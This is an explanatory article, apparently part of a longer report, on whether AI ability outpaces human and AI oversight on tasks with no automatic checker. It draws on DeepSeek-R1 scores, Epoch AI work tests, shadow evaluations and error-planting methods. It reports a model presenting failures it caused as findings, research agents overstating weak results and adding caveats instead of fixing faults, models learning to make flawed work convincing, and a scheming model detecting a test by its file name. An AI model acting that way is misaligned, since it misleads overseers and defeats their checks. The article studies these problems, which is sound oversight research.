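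The results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them discuss a debate, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it from a wrong one 25.8% of the time. This reversal was not statistically significant with three judges. With seven judges it was, and discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

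## Is AI ability furthest ahead of checking where no checker exists?

Nobody has yet shown whether AI ability is furthest ahead of checking on tasks that have no automatic checker. Current models do worse on open-ended work than on tasks a program can grade, and experts still find serious faults in that work. But weaker judges may miss those faults, and even experts have no answer key to correct their own mistakes when they estimate a model's ability on such work.

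### Measuring the gap

The gap in a domain is the quality of work a model can produce minus the highest quality at which a decomposed overseer still tells good work from bad. If $A$ is the model's ability and $C$ is the limit of checking, both on the same scale, then

$$\text{gap} = A - C$$

Suppose lawyers rate legal memos from 0 to 100. An overseer compares sound memos with copies that have a serious error added. It reliably picks the sound version for memos of quality around 40 but does no better than guessing above 60, so $C$ is 60. A model that writes memos of quality 75 has a gap of 15, and the overseer can't tell which of its memos to trust. A model that writes at 50 has a gap of −10, and the overseer can still catch its errors.

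The gap between AI ability and checking can be large because the model is very good or because checking fails even at low ability. A formal proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid however hard the theorem is, so there is no gap in checking validity, even for an excellent model. In the Scale AI experiment, however, even a small model wrote answers that a medical rubric favoured but the judges rated worse overall.

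Scores from training mix what a model can do with how faithful its feedback is. In their survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues evaluate the two separately. They warn that a model and its evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

There are two hypotheses about how far AI ability is ahead of checking on tasks without a checker. The lag hypothesis is that models learn little where they get no reliable reward, so their ability stays low and the gap is small. The transfer hypothesis is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, but the answer matchers and test suites do not, so the gap is largest where no checker exists.

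Suppose an overseer can check research reports up to a quality of 50. If the lag hypothesis is right, a model trained mostly on mathematics and code might write reports of quality 45, for a gap of −5. If the transfer hypothesis is right, it might reach 80, for a gap of 30.

Some skills may also carry over better than others. If a model learned to argue fluently but not to weigh evidence, its reports would be no sounder, but their faults would be harder to see. The gap would then grow because $C$ fell, with no increase in $A$.

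### What carried over in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of its reasoning model, R1, so we can see whether training on automatically checked problems transfers to general requests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares replies to general requests with those of a baseline model, and the score corrects for length. R1-Zero, the version trained only on automatically checked problems, scored 24.7. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model, scored 70.0, and the finished R1 scored 87.6.

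The table, from *DeepSeek-R1*, shows the versions in between. Arena-Hard also uses a model judge, while AIME has numerical answers that a program can check.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement on checkable answers only | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand conversational examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
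| Dev2 | Reinforcement on reasoning tasks | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of reasoning and general examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement on reasoning tasks and preference scores | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Much of R1-Zero's shortfall may come from presentation, so its score is weaker support for the lag hypothesis than it looks. For example, R1-Zero tends to switch languages, which would put off a judge whatever the content of a response. Dev1, which was trained to imitate a few thousand conversational examples, scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval but 19 points lower on AIME. So few examples probably taught it more about how to reply than about the subjects of the requests.

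R1-Zero also scored only 46.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, compared with 71.7 for Dev1. A program can check whether a model followed those instructions, but R1-Zero had not been trained on them. Its weakness therefore extended to checkable tasks outside its training.

Dev1 and Dev2 offer a fairer comparison, because Dev1 had already learned a conversational style before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks began. That training raised the AIME score by 15 points but AlpacaEval by only 5.7, and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that this kind of training has limited influence on user-preference benchmarks.

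The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and the finished R1 is more favourable to the transfer hypothesis. R1's preference training built on V3's methods and used similar kinds of prompts, yet R1 scored 17.6 points higher on AlpacaEval. R1's reasoning may have started to help with general requests once the model had also learned to write for a reader.

Part of that increase may instead come from learning what model judges prefer. R1's reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response in each pair using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The researchers showed V3 each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses comparable. These precautions reduce model judges' known biases involving response order and length but leave others, such as the preference for invented policies that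 Liu and colleagues later found.

DeepSeek also trained much less on tasks for which it had no checker. It used human-annotated examples and a short run of reinforcement learning for these tasks, and its researchers say that extending large-scale reinforcement learning to them is an open challenge. The lag hypothesis describes this mechanism, but we can't tell from an early 2025 model how much ability carries over to such tasks in late 2026.

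### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

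Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

Epoch's next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

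The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This may matter more for oversight than the low scores do. A decomposed overseer built from such models could approve weak research whose faults a person would notice, and asking several copies of the same model would not remove a preference they share.

Epoch's grading is a form of decomposed oversight, since people judged the work against separate criteria. The graders found faults in every model's work, so on these tasks experts were still ahead of the models. This is consistent with the lag hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence about overseers who know the subject less well than Epoch's staff.

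AI is also improving quickly at this kind of work. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the remaining scores then understate how much of the job models can do.

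The Remote Labor Index measures something similar on freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on only 2.5% of projects when the index began, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models automate substantially more than their predecessors.

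Strength in one checkable subject doesn't guarantee equal strength in another, either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If all reasoning ability carried over fully, the same model would probably lead in both.

### Giving agents an open research question

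AI research is a harder test, because an agent has to decide what to investigate and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

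The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to the authors' own, but tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

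The agents also had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

The AI reviewers' record is consistent with the lag hypothesis, which predicts that checking would be ahead of ability here, but a reviewer that rejects every paper would have the same record. To find out whether the AI reviewers could tell good work from bad, someone would have to give them the original researchers' papers as well.

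Three of the study's co-authors have since made the broader claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). Their essay, which announces a new research organisation, cites the shadow evaluations, so it is not independent evidence. Two projects from one period can show that open-ended performance is low, but not that it is falling further behind. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which could show whether the gap is growing.

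Their chasm also differs from the gap between ability and checking, because it compares one kind of ability with another. A model could be far worse at research than at mathematics and still produce research with faults that a weak overseer cannot find.

### The argument that broad training will carry over

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended something close to the transfer hypothesis in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects that continuing to train models on a wider range of tasks, most of them checkable, will also make the models good at other work.

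*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, summarises the disagreement. Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years, and his remaining doubt came partly from the need for verification. Patel suggested that this need shows models are not general. Amodei answered that they already generalise a great deal, and that even if they didn't reach the level he expects, they could still do every verifiable task.

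Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the interview, question what the existing successes show. Models write well, for instance, although no program can check an essay. But people can judge writing reliably enough for their judgements to be used in training, and developers train models on similar writing tasks using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own work. That training explains good writing better than transfer from mathematics does. It would not help on a task where human judgement is systematically wrong, because the feedback would reward wrong answers.

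DeepSeek's results partly support this reply, since scores on general requests rose most when training included conversational examples or preference rewards. But they are a weak test of Amodei's prediction, because DeepSeek trained on a fairly narrow set of reasoning problems and his prediction concerns a much broader set. Bowkis and colleagues offer another explanation for good writing, but no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

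A developer could also choose training tasks that closely resemble the hard one. Suppose the developer wants an AI agent to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody has an answer key for such designs, but the agent can practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and a program can grade its predictions. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what drives a model's behaviour, and that knowledge could help it design new experiments.

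But existing tests may not measure honesty well. A model might behave honestly only because it recognises that it is being tested, and the agent would then learn to predict behaviour under testing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the practice task is no better than the evaluations behind it. To trust the transfer, a developer would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the experiments.

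If Amodei is right, progress on checkable tasks would raise $A$ on other tasks without necessarily raising $C$. If the gap then grew, it would be mainly because ability had transferred.

### When the check arrives late

In some fields a reliable check exists but takes too long to use as an ordinary training reward. In November 2026 OpenAI reported on proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6.2 model had helped design to attach to particular targets. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 proteins (about 11%) attached to their targets, according to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026).

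This is some evidence for the transfer hypothesis, because biologists usually rely on specialised models for this work. But according to OpenAI's own account, specialised models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the success rate reflects the combined system. It also doesn't show how much of the ability came from mathematics and code, and how much from biology in the training data.

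Laboratory tests can show whether a protein binds, however sophisticated its design, but the laboratory can check only a limited number of attempts. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts (512 in each of 10,400 steps), more than 16,000 times the number of proteins in OpenAI's tests.

Slow checks can limit AI ability even in software. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because the evaluations took so long, and it reports that R1 did not improve much on DeepSeek-V3 in that area. So the lag hypothesis may depend less on whether a checker exists than on how many attempts it can grade in the time available.

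People have to decide which designs to test before the result arrives. Passing the first test may not settle the question they care about, because a protein that binds its target may do nothing useful in the body. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials take years. At each stage, people have to rely on a fast judgement until a slower, better check is available.

### Estimating ability without a checker

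Without a checker, people estimate ability from the verdicts of fallible judges, which are also the verdicts whose reliability is in doubt. Let $s$ be the share of a model's reports that are sound, $a$ the chance that a judge accepts a sound report, and $b$ the chance that the judge accepts a flawed one. The share of reports that the judge accepts is

$$m = sa + (1-s)b$$

Suppose the judge accepts 54% of reports and $a$ is known to be 90%. This could happen if 40% of the reports are sound and the judge accepts 30% of the flawed ones (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54), or if 60% are sound and it accepts no flawed ones (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The acceptance rate and $a$ are therefore not enough to determine what share of flawed reports the judge accepts.

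Training can make the estimate worse. If the model still writes sound reports 40% of the time but learns to make its flawed reports look convincing, $b$ might rise from 30% to 60%. The judge would then accept 72% of the reports, and the model would appear to have improved by 18 points even though its share of sound reports had not changed.

Judges can also underestimate a model. If none of them can follow a correct argument in a report, they may score it as confused. Studies that treat expert judgement as the truth therefore can't detect ability beyond the experts' own, which is where the transfer hypothesis predicts the largest gaps.

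The original authors in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases but consider the papers unambiguously poor. Some of the failures were not a matter of taste, since both papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable measure. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a developer submits many AI-written papers and announces only the acceptances, readers can learn little about the usual quality of the work from a few successes.

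### Comparing experts with non-experts

One way around the measurement problem is to have non-experts oversee tasks that experts can judge. Experts first sort a set of reports by quality and identify the flawed ones. Non-experts then try to tell the good reports from the bad, with and without decomposition.

Suppose non-experts who use decomposition recognise the sound report in 90% of pairs at a basic level, 75% at an intermediate level and 52% at an advanced level. Their limit lies somewhere between intermediate and advanced. If experts rate a model's own reports as advanced, the model's gap is positive for these overseers. If non-experts without decomposition already fail at the intermediate level, decomposition has raised the level that non-experts can check.

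The shadow evaluations could supply material for such a test, since agents and researchers wrote papers on the same questions. Non-experts could split the comparison of each pair of papers into smaller questions, then try to pick the better paper. Two pairs would be far too few, and the test would also need strong papers by agents and weak papers by people. Otherwise the non-experts could succeed just by recognising an AI system's style.

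This approach can measure both sides of the gap, but only up to the level of the experts. Applying the result to work that experts misjudge requires assuming that a method that helps a novice catch an intermediate researcher's mistakes will also help an expert catch a more capable model's mistakes. And if the experts share the non-experts' mistaken assumptions, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

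### Waiting for the outcome

A second approach is to record an overseer's verdicts before the true result is known. For the protein designs, an overseer could have named the 50 most promising of the 322 before the laboratory tests. A random 50 would include 5 or 6 of the 35 successes on average, so an overseer that found 20 would clearly have some ability to tell good designs from bad. The tests would also measure the model's ability without relying on anyone's opinion.

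Researchers don't always have to wait for results, because the results of recently completed projects are already known. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent such a project's early notes, code and meeting records, then comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. They also propose having agents predict groups of related events, to test whether the agents combine correlated evidence properly.

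Known outcomes are better evidence than approval, but some arrive very late. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually changed their minds. If a test had used the expert consensus of 1880 as its answer key, a model that correctly rejected the aether would have lost marks.

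Some outcomes are too dangerous to wait for, such as whether a new model turns out to be scheming after its release. Outcomes from safer projects can show how well a checking method works in general, but using them to judge such a model requires another assumption about transfer, that the overseer's ability on those projects carries over to this one.

### Planting errors

Experimenters can also insert errors into sound work and count how many an overseer finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this test for whole collections of research papers. One team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in the papers, and another team tries to find them using its own agents.

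Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can directly measure the limit of checking and compare decomposition methods. They can also make the errors more subtle until the overseers fail. This works even when nobody can say how good the papers are overall, but it doesn't estimate how good a model's own work would be.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 45 of 60 planted errors (75%) and 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers originally had about 40, and 10 remain. If reviewers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the papers had about 80, and 50 remain.

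Real errors are probably harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers overlook, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make some mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might build a test of whether a model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py". A model that can see the file name can detect that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is no longer evidence that it isn't scheming, even if the test's code is correct.
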